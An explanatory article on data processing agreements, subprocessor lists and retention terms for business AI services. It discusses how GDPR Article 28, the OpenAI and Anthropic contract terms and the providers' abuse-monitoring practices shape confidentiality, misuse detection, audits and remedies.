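# Data processing agreements and subprocessor lists in AI governance

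## What data processing agreements and subprocessor lists are

A data processing agreement (DPA) is a contract between an organisation responsible for personal data and a company that handles the data on its behalf. An accompanying subprocessor list names other companies that may handle the data, such as a data centre operator. European Union law requires the contract, so companies that sell software to businesses publish a standard version, which many call a data processing addendum.

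When a business buys access to an AI model, its staff send prompts and files to the seller and receive the model's outputs, all of which are customer content. The data processing agreement (DPA), the subprocessor list and the retention terms, which set how long the seller keeps the content, largely determine which companies receive a prompt, when they delete it and whose staff may read it.

AI companies also use customer content for safety. They run automated checks on it to find forbidden uses of their models, such as getting help with a cyberattack, and staff or contractors may read what the checks flag. This is called abuse monitoring, and a company that keeps prompts for a month can examine more than one that deletes them immediately. Data processing agreements and subprocessor lists therefore matter for AI governance. They may change what AI companies do for safety, or they may only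 record what the companies had already decided for other reasons.

### Controllers, processors and subprocessors

The roles come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which applies to personal data. ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* describes personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021), which contains a model DPA, restates the definitions of controller and processor. A controller determines the purposes and means of the processing, alone or jointly with others. A processor processes personal data on the controller's behalf. A subprocessor is another company that the processor engages for part of the work.

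A bank that decides to have an AI tool summarise its clients' loan files is a controller. The software company that runs the tool is a processor, and the cloud company that rents servers to the software company is a subprocessor. In American privacy law, the roles comparable to controller and processor are called "business" and "service provider". The *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers both sets of terms, so one document can serve customers in Europe and the United States.

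Whether a party is a controller or a processor depends on what it actually does, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explained in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). Contract terms can help identify the controller but are not always decisive. A party can be a controller without having access to the data. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing.

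Abuse monitoring depends heavily on how long a company keeps data and who may see it. Formally, the customer makes both decisions as the controller. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020), describing the EDPB's draft guidelines, listed them among the "essential means" of processing, which only a controller may determine. A processor may decide practical matters, such as which software or security measures to use. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, objected in its *Response to EDPB consultation on draft Guidelines* that retention periods are often off-the-shelf elements of a processor's service. The draft partly allowed for this, since a processor may offer a standard service if the controller approves it. In practice, many buyers of AI services can probably only choose among retention settings the provider has written, or decide not to buy.

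### What Article 28 puts in the contract

Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of lawful handling. The parties need a binding written contract that describes the processing: its subject matter, duration, nature and purpose, the type of personal data and the categories of people concerned. The contract must also contain these obligations:

- The processor handles personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires something else. In that case it tells the controller first, if the law allows. It must also warn the controller at once if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law.
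- Everyone whom the processor authorises to handle the data owes a duty of confidentiality. The European Commission's model adds that staff may have access only as far as strictly necessary to implement, manage and monitor the contract.
- The processor takes appropriate security measures. Under the model, the parties weigh the state of the art, the cost and the risk to the people concerned.
- The processor engages a subprocessor only with the controller's written authorisation, which can be specific (one company at a time) or general. With a general authorisation, the processor announces planned changes and the controller has an opportunity to object. The subprocessor must accept the same data protection obligations, and the first processor remains fully liable for its failures.
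- The processor assists the controller when people exercise their rights over their data, and with security, breach notices and risk assessments.
- When the service ends, the processor deletes or returns the personal data, as the controller chooses, unless the law requires storage.
- The processor supplies the information that the controller needs to verify compliance, and allows audits, including inspections.

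Companies may negotiate their own text or adopt all or part of the Commission's model. The model's clauses are fixed, and the parties use annexes to specify the data, the duration of the processing and the security measures. If the controller authorises subprocessors individually, the annexes also name them.

Article 28 sets no fixed retention period while the service continues, and its duty to delete data begins when the service ends. A zero data retention (ZDR) term therefore goes beyond what the article requires, because the provider agrees not to store customer content after processing a request, with listed exceptions. The article also has no rule on misuse of the service, so it neither requires nor forbids a processor to look for harmful prompts. A provider that wants to look for them must do so within the customer's documented instructions or be responsible for the activity as a controller.

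### How the DPA fits with the other documents

A DPA is usually one of several documents in a larger contract. The main document is the services agreement, which covers price, ownership, liability and termination, and usually incorporates the others by reference. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, incorporate the DPA, the usage policy and a set of service-specific terms. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the models, and abuse monitoring checks for violations of it. Service-specific terms add rules for particular products or models.

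Because the documents overlap, a buyer needs to know which one prevails. Anthropic's DPA overrides the services agreement where the two conflict. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the customer's agreement. A lawyer who reads only the main contract can miss the clause that settles a question about data retention.

Retention settings have legal force. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), instructions that a customer gives through the service's configuration tools count as the documented instructions that Article 28 requires. The customer also accepts responsibility for configuring matters such as retention periods lawfully. An administrator who changes a setting in the account can therefore change what the provider may do with the data.

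The documents also differ in what they protect. OpenAI's DPA defines "Customer Data" as personal data only. A bank's source code or trading formula often contains no personal data, in which case the DPA does not cover it. The confidentiality clause of the services agreement protects it instead. Both OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (May 2025 version) and Anthropic's commercial terms treat all customer content as the customer's confidential information, which the provider may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract.

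That clause restricts use and disclosure, but it does not impose all of Article 28's requirements, such as advance notice of new subprocessors. However, Anthropic's DPA applies its security and deletion clauses to all data that a customer submits, while its clauses on instructions and subprocessors cover only personal data.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose an employee at a Frankfurt bank asks an AI assistant to summarise a client's loan file. The bank buys the assistant from a software company, which buys access to a model.

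The GDPR applies directly to the bank because the bank is the controller. The bank's internal rules determine which files staff may put into the tool.

The prompt then reaches the software company under the DPA between that company and the bank. That company's subprocessor list shows where the prompt may go next. The *Data Subprocessor List* (2026) from Rox, a business software company, is typical. It lists Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as infrastructure, and OpenAI and Anthropic as AI providers, with a note that zero data retention policies are in place for both. Each entry gives a name, a purpose and a country, so a reader can see where the prompt may go but not what each company does with it.

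A cloud host contracts with the software company to store or run its application. The host can also provide AI services. In May 2026, Zapier's *Subprocessor list* (2026) described Amazon Web Services as both a cloud service and an AI provider for Zapier, which sells workflow automation. If the software company buys the model through a cloud platform, the platform's terms and abuse monitoring can apply. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, has an abuse monitoring system.

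If the software company buys directly from the model provider, a separate DPA between those two companies governs the provider's processing, and the bank is not a party to it. Under OpenAI's DPA, OpenAI acts as a sub-processor when its customer is itself a processor. Article 28 requires the software company to pass its obligations on to the model provider and keeps the software company liable to the bank. The bank would normally have to pursue the software company rather than OpenAI, because the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement rules out rights for third parties. The software company also holds the account with the retention settings, so a bank that wants zero data retention at the model provider depends on the software company to obtain it and switch it on.

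The chain may continue, since model providers rent servers too. In *Do you host your models on EU servers?*, Anthropic tells business customers that it uses several cloud providers. *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports the European Data Protection Board's view that a controller must receive details of every subprocessor and check that each can meet its obligations. Under that view, the bank must check its supplier's list and the lists of the companies on it.

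A model provider may run the prompt and the output through a safety classifier, an automated model that scores text for signs of harmful use. The usage policy defines which uses are forbidden, the services agreement permits the provider to check for them, and the retention terms determine what data it keeps afterwards. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement allowed it to use customer content to provide the services, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. By default, according to OpenAI's *Your data*, abuse monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it is reasonably necessary to protect against harm.

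It is less clear on whose behalf the classifier runs. OpenAI's DPA makes the services agreement part of the customer's instructions, so monitoring under that agreement counts as something the customer asked for. But the EDPB considers the facts as well as the wording, and a regulator could conclude that a provider enforcing its own policy is pursuing its own purpose and is a controller for that part of the work.

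A flagged prompt may reach a human reviewer. A routine loan summary should not, but a false alarm could send it there. If the reviewer works for an outside company, the model provider's subprocessor list should name that company. OpenAI explained in its *Sub-processor list April 2025 update* (2025) that it may share samples of flagged content with moderation contractors. Its *Sub-processor list* of 2026 lets the contractors keep samples only for the period of review. Anthropic stores data in the United States but may process it for safety-related review in any country where it or its affiliates operate. A reviewer could therefore read the Frankfurt client's details under documents that the bank never signed.

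### No training, no storage and no human access

A promise of no training means that the provider will not use customer content to improve its models. Buyers often confuse it with other promises about their data, such as deletion. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid training on customer content, although its *Service Specific Terms* let a customer choose to allow it. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Neither promise covers deletion. By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, even if it never trains on them.

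Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store a customer's content, but it may still scan that content. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps flagged images for manual review, even for ZDR customers. In *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI attributes this exception to its legal duty to report such material. Some product features also have to store data to work, so customers who use them give up part of the protection.

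A provider that promises no human access can still store content for weeks and let only automated systems examine it. OpenAI has a retention mode like this, with an exception where the law requires human review. This may satisfy a buyer worried mainly about strangers reading client files, but one worried about a leak or a court order may still object because the data exist.

These restrictions have very different effects on safety. A ban on training does not affect abuse monitoring. A ban on storage removes the records an investigator could search for patterns across many requests. A ban on human access allows automated checks to continue but removes the person who might correct their errors. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* warns customers that detection may be less accurate without human review.

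## Why contracts between companies could, or could not, govern AI safety

In private governance, private parties restrict companies' conduct for purposes usually left to governments, such as preventing pollution. A company can do this by contract, making its business conditional on how another company behaves. AI buyers and providers could in principle set safety rules for each other this way without waiting for legislation. Most of the evidence that such contracts work comes from environmental protection and privacy, and it applies only partly to AI.

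### What large buyers can demand

Vandenbergh (2007), in *The New Wal-Mart Effect*, studied 74 of the largest firms in eight retail and industrial sectors. He found that 53% imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers, and that these firms made more than 78% of the group's sales. Public pressure seems to have been one cause. The hardware chain Home Depot adopted its requirements after hundreds of protests by environmental groups, and its competitor Lowe's reportedly followed after two phone calls.

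Vandenbergh argues that these contracts fill gaps in public regulation. A government may have no practical way to regulate a factory or forest abroad, but a retailer can refuse to buy goods produced there.

The evidence that the requirements changed suppliers' conduct is weaker. Only 24 of the 74 firms set environmental performance standards, which could improve conduct even where local law was lax. Vandenbergh also examined 52 supply agreements that companies had filed with the US securities regulator in 2001. Eleven had environmental provisions, and two of those demanded more than compliance with the law. None of the agreements had an importer from a developed country imposing environmental requirements on a firm in a developing country, the arrangement that most interested him.

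A bank that buys access to an AI model could make similar demands, for example that the provider test the model for dangerous abilities. Abuse monitoring is a harder case because the bank would be asking the provider to watch the bank and its users more closely, whereas a retailer that demands sustainable fish is asking its supplier to change. Some buyers may still want monitoring, since it could reveal a stolen password or a dishonest employee. But they could ask for alerts about their own accounts without agreeing to let the provider keep their files.

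The AI provider may be the closer parallel to Wal-Mart, because it deals with many companies and can make access conditional on a usage policy. Contracts could then protect the public if providers used their bargaining power for that purpose, even against their customers' wishes.

### Exit, voice and standard terms

Buyers can put pressure on a provider by leaving or by complaining, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He considered that exit generally required no sacrifice unless the customer felt loyalty, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money.

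Leaving an AI provider can be difficult. An office that uses a model to draft letters can probably switch easily, but a software company that has built a product around one model must test a replacement and may have to notify its own customers of a new subprocessor. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes the dependence between customer and provider as unequal. A customer may rely on the provider for a critical function, while the provider relies only a little on each of its many customers, which gives the provider more power.

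Partial freedom to leave an AI company may serve customers poorly. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later response to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to dissatisfied members when leaving is easy or impossible, and that problems arise when it is possible but difficult. Many business customers of AI companies are probably in that middle position. The paper's argument concerns public goods and political institutions, however, so the comparison is loose.

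Most customers also do not write the terms. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI services use standard-form contracts, at least for smaller clients, and typically make few checks on who customers are or what they intend. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* discusses AI vendor contracts that limit providers' liability and move compliance burdens to customers. A government or a buyer with a large budget may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small firm usually cannot.

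This is a strong objection to the idea that buyers govern AI through contracts, but a weaker one to the idea that contracts govern AI at all, because a provider can use one standard document to impose a safety rule on every customer. Small customers may also benefit from a large buyer's demands if the provider adds what that buyer negotiated to its standard terms. But the provider makes the initial choice of standard terms, and *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Cobbe and Singh, 2021) argues that AI providers already hold significant power because so many applications depend on them.

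### Speed, borders and long supply chains

Contracts should be faster to change than statutes, since two companies can amend an agreement without waiting for a legislature to act. Lawyers at Robinson & Cole go further in the National Law Review (2026) and claim that AI governance "has moved into the agreement".

Publicly filed contracts give little support to that claim. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 technology services and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that AI-specific terms rarely appeared. The sample probably misses most of the standard terms that AI providers publish online, which a provider can revise for all its customers at once. The advantage in speed may therefore belong mainly to providers, who can use it to weaken protections as well as to add them.

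Contracts can also apply across borders. A customer in Germany can hold a provider in California to a deletion deadline even if Californian law sets none. However, companies can also use cross-border contracts to avoid rules. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers extend their supply chains across borders partly to reduce cost and legal risk.

It is less clear how far a contract reaches along a supply chain. Vandenbergh found little sign that environmental requirements extended past a firm's direct suppliers. Ford, for instance, required environmental certification from its direct suppliers but only encouraged it among the companies that supplied them. Data processing agreements have an advantage because Article 28 requires processors to pass their duties on to subprocessors.

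Even so, a company can hardly enforce duties on businesses it does not know about. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what one company can see of its supply chain the "accountability horizon", and it may be only a step or two away. The chain can also change from one request to the next, for example when the result from one service determines whether another receives the data. A subprocessor list extends the horizon by naming companies. But the duties that Article 28 passes along concern personal data, so even a complete list and a perfect chain of contracts might not require anyone to detect misuse.

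### How a clause can change what a company does

A written promise has an effect only if people inside the company act on it. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers identified by their peers as industry leaders. A 1994 study had found that American firms neglected privacy, but by the time of the interviews, firms were spending heavily on it, and some had privacy officers among their senior executives.

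In their summary for the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2010), Bamberger and Mulligan explain that these officers gained influence by using outside threats to win arguments inside the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish "unfair" or "deceptive" practices, and companies could not be sure in advance which practices would count. State laws that required firms to disclose data breaches made careless handling of data expensive. Market pressure and the press also helped the officers.

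A demanding customer could pose a similar outside threat. If a large bank refuses to sign without a deletion deadline, the provider's privacy officer has a commercial reason to have engineers build deletion into the system. An employee who wants better misuse detection would need a comparable threat, which customers are less likely to make.

This evidence is limited because interviews with admired privacy officers probably show firms at their best. Waldman (2018), which builds on the study, argues that the engineers who design products must make privacy a priority. The findings also suggest that much of the effect came from law, so they do not show what contracts could achieve alone.

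Formal requirements can produce paperwork instead of better practice. *Privacy on the Ground*, by Bamberger and Mulligan, found that companies in more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended towards compliance processes rather than making privacy part of their ordinary work. The law also requires data processing agreements, so companies could easily treat them as paperwork too.

### Harm to people outside the contract

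Suppose a software company and an AI provider agree that the provider will not store prompts. A criminal then uses the software company's product to prepare an attack on a hospital, spreading the work over hundreds of requests that each look harmless. Stored prompts might have revealed the pattern. The hospital bears the harm, but it had no part in the negotiation, and neither company had to consider its interests.

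Economists call such a cost an externality. It seems the most serious problem for the theory, because better bargaining between the companies would not remove it. More powerful buyers might obtain stronger confidentiality and leave the hospital worse off.

The environmental contracts show that companies sometimes protect outsiders. In Vandenbergh's account, campaign groups told consumers about the damage and threatened boycotts, giving retailers a reason to act. Such pressure depends on public knowledge, and contract terms are seldom public. Outsiders also have little or no part in writing or enforcing them. Consumers can understand a picture of a cleared forest more easily than a clause about log retention, and those who care about retention may well want less of it.

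Companies also protect outsiders when they would otherwise pay for the harm themselves. Vandenbergh examined 357 credit agreements with environmental terms and found that 88% required the borrower to obey environmental law and 60% let the lender monitor the borrower after the deal closed. Lenders could lose money if a borrower polluted. By analogy, AI providers and their customers would have more reason to agree on misuse monitoring if courts made them pay for attacks they could have detected.

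Contracts are also hard to enforce. Usually only the parties can sue, and a customer that never learns of a breach will not sue. Vandenbergh cites research on oil tankers that shows how much it helps if someone can check compliance. Tanker operators largely ignored treaty limits on discharging oil at sea. They complied much more with a rule requiring pollution-control equipment, partly because insurers and ship inspectors could refuse to cover or certify a tanker without it. An AI customer can check the retention setting in its account, but it cannot easily check that the provider has deleted the data.

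Public authorities can partly fill this gap. The FTC could treat a false promise about data as deceptive, and European data protection authorities can act on breaches of the GDPR. But their involvement mostly strengthens promises of confidentiality, and it gives the hospital no right to insist that anyone look for the attack.

### Why a provider might monitor, or avoid it

Providers have their own reasons to look for misuse. It can damage their reputation, breach their terms of service or involve attempts to steal the model, according to *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020). The paper proposes that providers search for warning signs in how customers use a service. With facial recognition, for example, a very high rate of requests could indicate mass surveillance.

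Looking for some of these signs conflicts little with confidentiality, because providers charge by the request and so already record how many each customer makes. Detecting other signs requires the content of requests, or records from several accounts over time. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, sets out the main design choices: whether to examine content or only metadata (facts about a request, such as its time and size), whether to compare customers with one another, and how long to keep records. Confidentiality and retention terms can restrict all of these choices.

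Javadi and colleagues also explain in the 2020 paper why a provider might prefer not to monitor its customers. Customers may refuse monitoring because their work is commercially sensitive. Monitoring is also likely to make the provider a data controller, with more legal duties. If the data reveal matters such as people's health or religion, the provider would probably need those people's explicit consent, but it might be unable to identify them without first examining the data.

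Liability rules could add to this reluctance. At the time, EU law protected companies from liability for illegal content they hosted if they did not know about it, or if they removed it quickly once they did. The paper warned that AI providers, if the protection covered them at all, might "play dumb" to keep it. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has since reduced this problem by providing that a company does not lose the protection merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content in good faith.

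A legal duty to monitor could also supply the legal basis that providers lack for examining sensitive data, and customers could not use a contract to opt out of the monitoring. American law already contains comparable duties. The Institute for Law & AI points to the Bank Secrecy Act and to laws on child sexual abuse material, which require private companies to record possible crimes, report them to the authorities, or both.

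### What the arguments predict

If these arguments are right, contracts should bind providers most tightly on confidentiality and training. Buyers care about both, and a provider that refuses to commit to them may lose whole industries as customers. According to the IAPP's *Contracting around AI*, such commitments enable banks, health care facilities and law firms to adopt generative AI. Providers are therefore likely to offer them to small customers as well as large ones, with few exceptions. The theory would be weaker if major providers regularly trained on business customers' content without permission and still kept those customers.

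Retention terms will probably vary more. Buyers want short periods, while providers have reasons to keep some records, including abuse monitoring. A likely result is a standard period for most customers and a shorter one, or no storage, for customers with more bargaining power or especially sensitive data.

Contracts between companies probably do little to protect people who are not party to them. Usage policies will forbid harmful conduct, but providers will probably reserve a right to monitor without accepting a duty to do so. Agreements are unlikely to require anyone to preserve evidence of misuse or warn a likely victim. If ordinary commercial contracts did contain such duties without a law requiring them, the objection that contracts don't protect outsiders would be much weaker than it appears.

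When confidentiality and misuse detection conflict, contracts will probably favor the buyer's interest in confidentiality unless the provider refuses to agree or the law requires monitoring. A provider is more likely to refuse if customers have no good alternative and if it expects to be blamed for a serious incident. The 2026 dispute over keeping prompts for 30 days is a fairly direct test of this prediction.

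Contract text alone cannot show that contracts change a provider's safety practices, because the provider may decide on a practice first and write the terms afterwards. Better evidence would come from a provider that monitors customers differently because their terms differ, or that changes its systems after buyers object to a clause. If a provider ran the same checks on all customers regardless of their terms, that would be evidence that its contracts had little influence on safety. Contracts should also be judged against the realistic alternative, which Vandenbergh takes to be the weak regulation that would otherwise apply, because a modest contractual safeguard is worth more where no law requires one.

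## What the agreements of the main AI providers say

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the standard terms on which businesses buy access to their models. Those terms largely match the prediction that contracts will protect confidentiality and leave misuse monitoring to the provider. They give customers fairly specific rights over their personal data. They also give the provider wide permission to look for misuse, but don't require it to monitor at all or to monitor well.

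OpenAI's current DPA (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's on 24 February 2025. Both companies put many of the terms on suspension, liability and disputes in their services agreements.

### The two DPAs compared

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Delivering the services under the agreement and the DPA | Providing or maintaining the services, including their quality, security and integrity |
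| Notice of new subprocessors | Blog post, notice in the service or other reasonable means; email for subscribers | Reasonable notice before the subprocessor gets access to personal data |
| Objection to new subprocessors | Within 30 days; if talks fail, either side may terminate the affected services, with a refund of prepaid fees | Within 15 days, on reasonable privacy or security grounds; then good-faith talks |
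| Notice of a data breach | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours at most |
| Audit by the customer | At most once a year, where data protection law requires it, at the customer's expense | Normally at most once in 12 months, on agreed terms, at the customer's expense |
| Deletion when the contract ends | On the customer's instruction, unless the law requires storage | Within 30 days, unless the law, a dispute or the need to combat harmful use requires storage |

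OpenAI's customers can object to a new subprocessor, but the company does not have to drop it. If OpenAI reasonably judges that no alternative is commercially feasible, or if the two sides cannot agree within 30 days, either side may end the affected services. A customer that objects could therefore lose access to them.

Anthropic's DPA gives customers no special right to terminate over a subprocessor, but Anthropic's commercial terms let them leave at any time. The main practical difference is that OpenAI promises a refund in this situation and Anthropic does not. Under either contract, a bank that did not want a particular moderation contractor to read its flagged prompts would probably have to change its AI provider, and the provider would keep using the contractor for other customers.

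Microsoft treats AI suppliers differently from its other subprocessors. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days*, the company now gives 30 days' notice of new subprocessors that support AI functions, which can include suppliers of the underlying models and of safety evaluation tools. The DPA does not cover every Microsoft product. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update August 2026* (2026) gives the example of Web IQ, which lets AI applications use material from the web. A buyer therefore has to check each feature as well as the provider.

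Anthropic's 48-hour limit for reporting data breaches gives customers a definite deadline to enforce, whereas the parties can dispute what "without undue delay" means. Customers need prompt notice because they cannot warn the people affected until they know about the breach.

Both clauses concern data security failures, such as leaks. If a provider found that someone was using a customer's product to plan a cyberattack, the breach clause would not normally require it to tell the customer or the intended victim.

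### How the terms have changed since 2024

Anthropic's May 2024 terms gave customers ten days to object to a subprocessor and set no deadline in hours for breach notices. The 2025 DPA improved both terms and extended the duty to delete from personal data to everything a customer submits. However, the 2024 terms required deletion within 30 days of the contract's end without exception, while the 2025 DPA added three exceptions, including one for combating harmful use.

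OpenAI's terms changed in a similar way. Its February 2024 DPA gave customers 15 days to object to a subprocessor, and only on reasonable grounds relating to data protection. The current DPA gives them 30 days and sets no such condition. But in the 2024 DPA, OpenAI also promised to keep personal data sent through the API for at most 30 days, unless the law required longer. The current DPA sets no limit on storage during the contract, so it does not rule out the longer storage that OpenAI's documentation allows to prevent harm.

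Both companies have therefore given customers better procedural rights while giving themselves more freedom to keep data for safety reasons. Customers probably didn't ask for the extra storage. The change fits better with the view that providers decide what they need for safety and then write it into their standard terms.

### Where the permission to monitor sits

OpenAI's 2024 DPA listed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among its purposes, as part of providing and supporting the services. The current DPA omits those words and allows OpenAI to process personal data only to deliver the services under the agreement, so a reader might think the company has stopped monitoring.

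OpenAI's services agreement, which forms part of the customer's instructions, now provides the permission for policy enforcement and abuse prevention. An earlier OpenAI enterprise agreement mentioned enforcing policies but not preventing abuse. The broader wording came with the services agreement that took effect on 31 May 2025, according to the forum post *New OpenAI Services Agreement*. A version approved for US federal buyers in April 2026 keeps this wording, so the current commercial agreement very probably does too.

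The move probably made little difference to what OpenAI may do, but it affects the customer in two ways. A privacy lawyer who reviews only the DPA will now miss the permission. OpenAI can also revise the services agreement for all its customers, with at least 30 days' notice if it considers the change material, although orders that a customer has already signed generally keep the old terms.

Anthropic's permission to monitor for abuse is less explicit. Its DPA lists "verifying or maintaining the quality, security, and integrity of the Services" as part of the processing, and abuse monitoring could fall under security or integrity. The commercial terms require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about their identity and their use of the models. They also allow Anthropic to suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the usage policy. These clauses imply that Anthropic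 checks for violations, but neither the DPA nor the main text of the commercial terms describes the checks.

Microsoft offers some generative AI features on Azure as previews before their full release. Under its preview terms, Microsoft may store prompts and outputs to monitor for abuse, and authorised employees may review data that its automated systems have flagged. Product documentation can set different rules.

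Anthropic's older terms are also relevant to whether a provider that enforces its own policy is still acting on the customer's behalf. The 2024 DPA applied its processor duties only "to the extent Anthropic acts as a Processor", and it included the EU's standard clauses for transfers between two controllers, so Anthropic seems to have left open whether it was a controller for some of its work. The 2025 DPA drops those clauses and simply calls Anthropic the customer's processor, though a regulator would not have to accept that label.

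Two other restrictions could affect monitoring, although neither mentions it. The first limits combining data from different customers, which a provider may need to do if an attacker uses several accounts. Under its DPA, Anthropic may not combine a customer's personal data with personal data from other sources, except as data protection law permits. OpenAI accepts a similar limit for data covered by California's privacy law. How far a provider may compare accounts therefore depends partly on exceptions in privacy statutes, which the contract does not specify.

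The other restriction limits how providers can learn from misuse. OpenAI may use customer content to prevent abuse, but not to develop or improve its services without the customer's agreement. These terms could be read as either allowing or forbidding OpenAI to train a safety classifier on prompts from a customer's users. The federal version is stricter because it also bars training "any models" on customer content, except for work done solely for the customer. Read literally, that includes safety classifiers. The training ban in Anthropic's commercial terms has no exception for safety either. Buyers value these restrictions for confidentiality, but they may make misuse detection harder to improve, though providers can train classifiers on other data.

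### Keeping evidence after the contract ends

Ordinary deletion duties could lead a provider to destroy evidence of misuse. If a provider closes an account because someone used it to prepare an attack on a hospital, it might delete the records within 30 days, before the hospital discovers the attack. Both companies make exceptions for this, but in different documents.

Under an exception in its DPA, Anthropic may keep customer data after the contract ends where this is "necessary to combat harmful use of the Services". The exception applies even if the content itself broke no rule. It sets no maximum period, and Anthropic does not have to tell the customer what it has kept.

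OpenAI's DPA allows storage after termination only where the law requires it. But the services agreement allows the company to keep "Abusive Customer Content" if the law requires this or if it is reasonably necessary to protect the services or a third party from harm. This exception applies despite anything to the contrary in the agreement, which incorporates the DPA, so OpenAI could argue that it overrides the DPA's deletion clause.

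"Abusive" here covers any prompt or output that violates the agreement's restrictions. These include bans on breaking the law or OpenAI's policies, building competing AI models, trading access keys and getting round usage limits. The requirement of harm narrows the exception, but harm to "the Services" could include damage to OpenAI's business. OpenAI could therefore use the clause to protect its commercial interests as well as the public.

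For European personal data, both exceptions are hard to reconcile with Article 28, whose only exception to deletion is a legal duty to store the data. A contract cannot simply add another. A provider that kept such data to investigate misuse would probably have to argue that it had its own legal basis and was acting as a controller, a role neither DPA provides for.

OpenAI's agreement lets the company share information about abusive content as well as store it. After suspending or terminating a customer's access, OpenAI may share this information where reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. It could therefore warn the hospital, but the hospital has no right to a warning. The exceptions also help only if the provider stored the content, which depends on the customer's retention settings.

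### What an audit can reach

Customers of both companies can ask for documents and, under some conditions, audit the provider. Anthropic supplies reports from its annual outside audits, such as a SOC 2 report, which covers a company's controls over matters like security. A customer that wants its own audit must agree with Anthropic on the date, scope and duration. It can conduct another within 12 months only if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it.

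OpenAI allows an audit only where data protection law requires one and the audit is needed to confirm that the company handles personal data as the DPA requires. Where the law permits, OpenAI may supply a summary of existing audit reports instead. Customers pay for their own audits, so most will probably settle for the summary.

An auditor could check whether the company deletes logs on schedule and whether staff need permission to open them. The auditor would have no basis for asking how many requests for help with cyberattacks the safety classifiers miss, or whether the company tested a model for dangerous abilities before selling access to it, because the DPAs contain no commitments on either subject.

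Anthropic's schedule of security measures specifies passwords of at least 16 characters, yearly security training for staff and yearly penetration tests, in which outside experts look for ways to break in. It also commits Anthropic to log employees' access to systems that hold customer data. These measures matter for abuse monitoring because they limit who can read stored prompts. But the schedule sets no standard for the accuracy of misuse detection.

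An audit could still reveal that a provider had misused monitoring data. OpenAI's DPA limits processing to the customer's instructions, so an auditor could object if the company used its abuse logs for marketing. But customers can't use audit rights to detect a provider that monitors too little or does it badly.

One customer's audit findings would also not normally reach other customers or the public. OpenAI treats audit results as its own confidential information. Anthropic lets a customer use them only to meet regulatory audit requirements or to confirm compliance with the DPA.

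### What a customer can do after a breach of contract

Suppose the Frankfurt bank buys directly from a model provider and discovers that the provider kept its prompts for three months instead of one. Its easiest remedy is probably to end the agreement. Anthropic's customers can do so at any time. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer can terminate for a material breach that OpenAI does not fix within 30 days of written notice. If the customer terminates for another reason, any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment may become due immediately, so the bank would want to be sure it could prove a material breach.

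If the bank wants compensation, it must first try to settle the matter informally. Anthropic's terms allow 45 days for this and OpenAI's allow 60. After that, either side can take the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator makes a binding decision. For European customers of Anthropic, the arbitrator sits in Dublin. Both companies rule out class actions, so customers with the same complaint cannot combine their claims in one lawsuit.

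Both agreements cap each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is usually a small amount. A firm that had paid $60,000 in that period could normally recover no more than that, even if a leak of its prompts cost it millions.

The exceptions to the cap differ:

- OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. For a breach of confidentiality or of its security measures, the customer can also claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but only up to the cap.
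- Anthropic's terms exclude indirect losses even for a breach of confidentiality. Only indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues, escape the limits. The indemnity that Anthropic gives covers only intellectual property claims.

The limits apply only as far as the law allows, and they do not bind regulators. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated tracker, indicates that the 12-month cap remains in the 1 January 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement.

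A court order might be more useful to the bank than damages. Anthropic's terms leave both sides free to seek one. OpenAI's agreement supports such orders against the disclosure of confidential information, but this may not help if a provider stores prompts for too long without disclosing them.

OpenAI warrants that its services will conform in all material respects to its documentation, which describes its retention periods. Its customers could therefore argue that a failure to delete data on time breaches the warranty as well as the DPA. Anthropic gives no comparable warranty and provides its services "as is".

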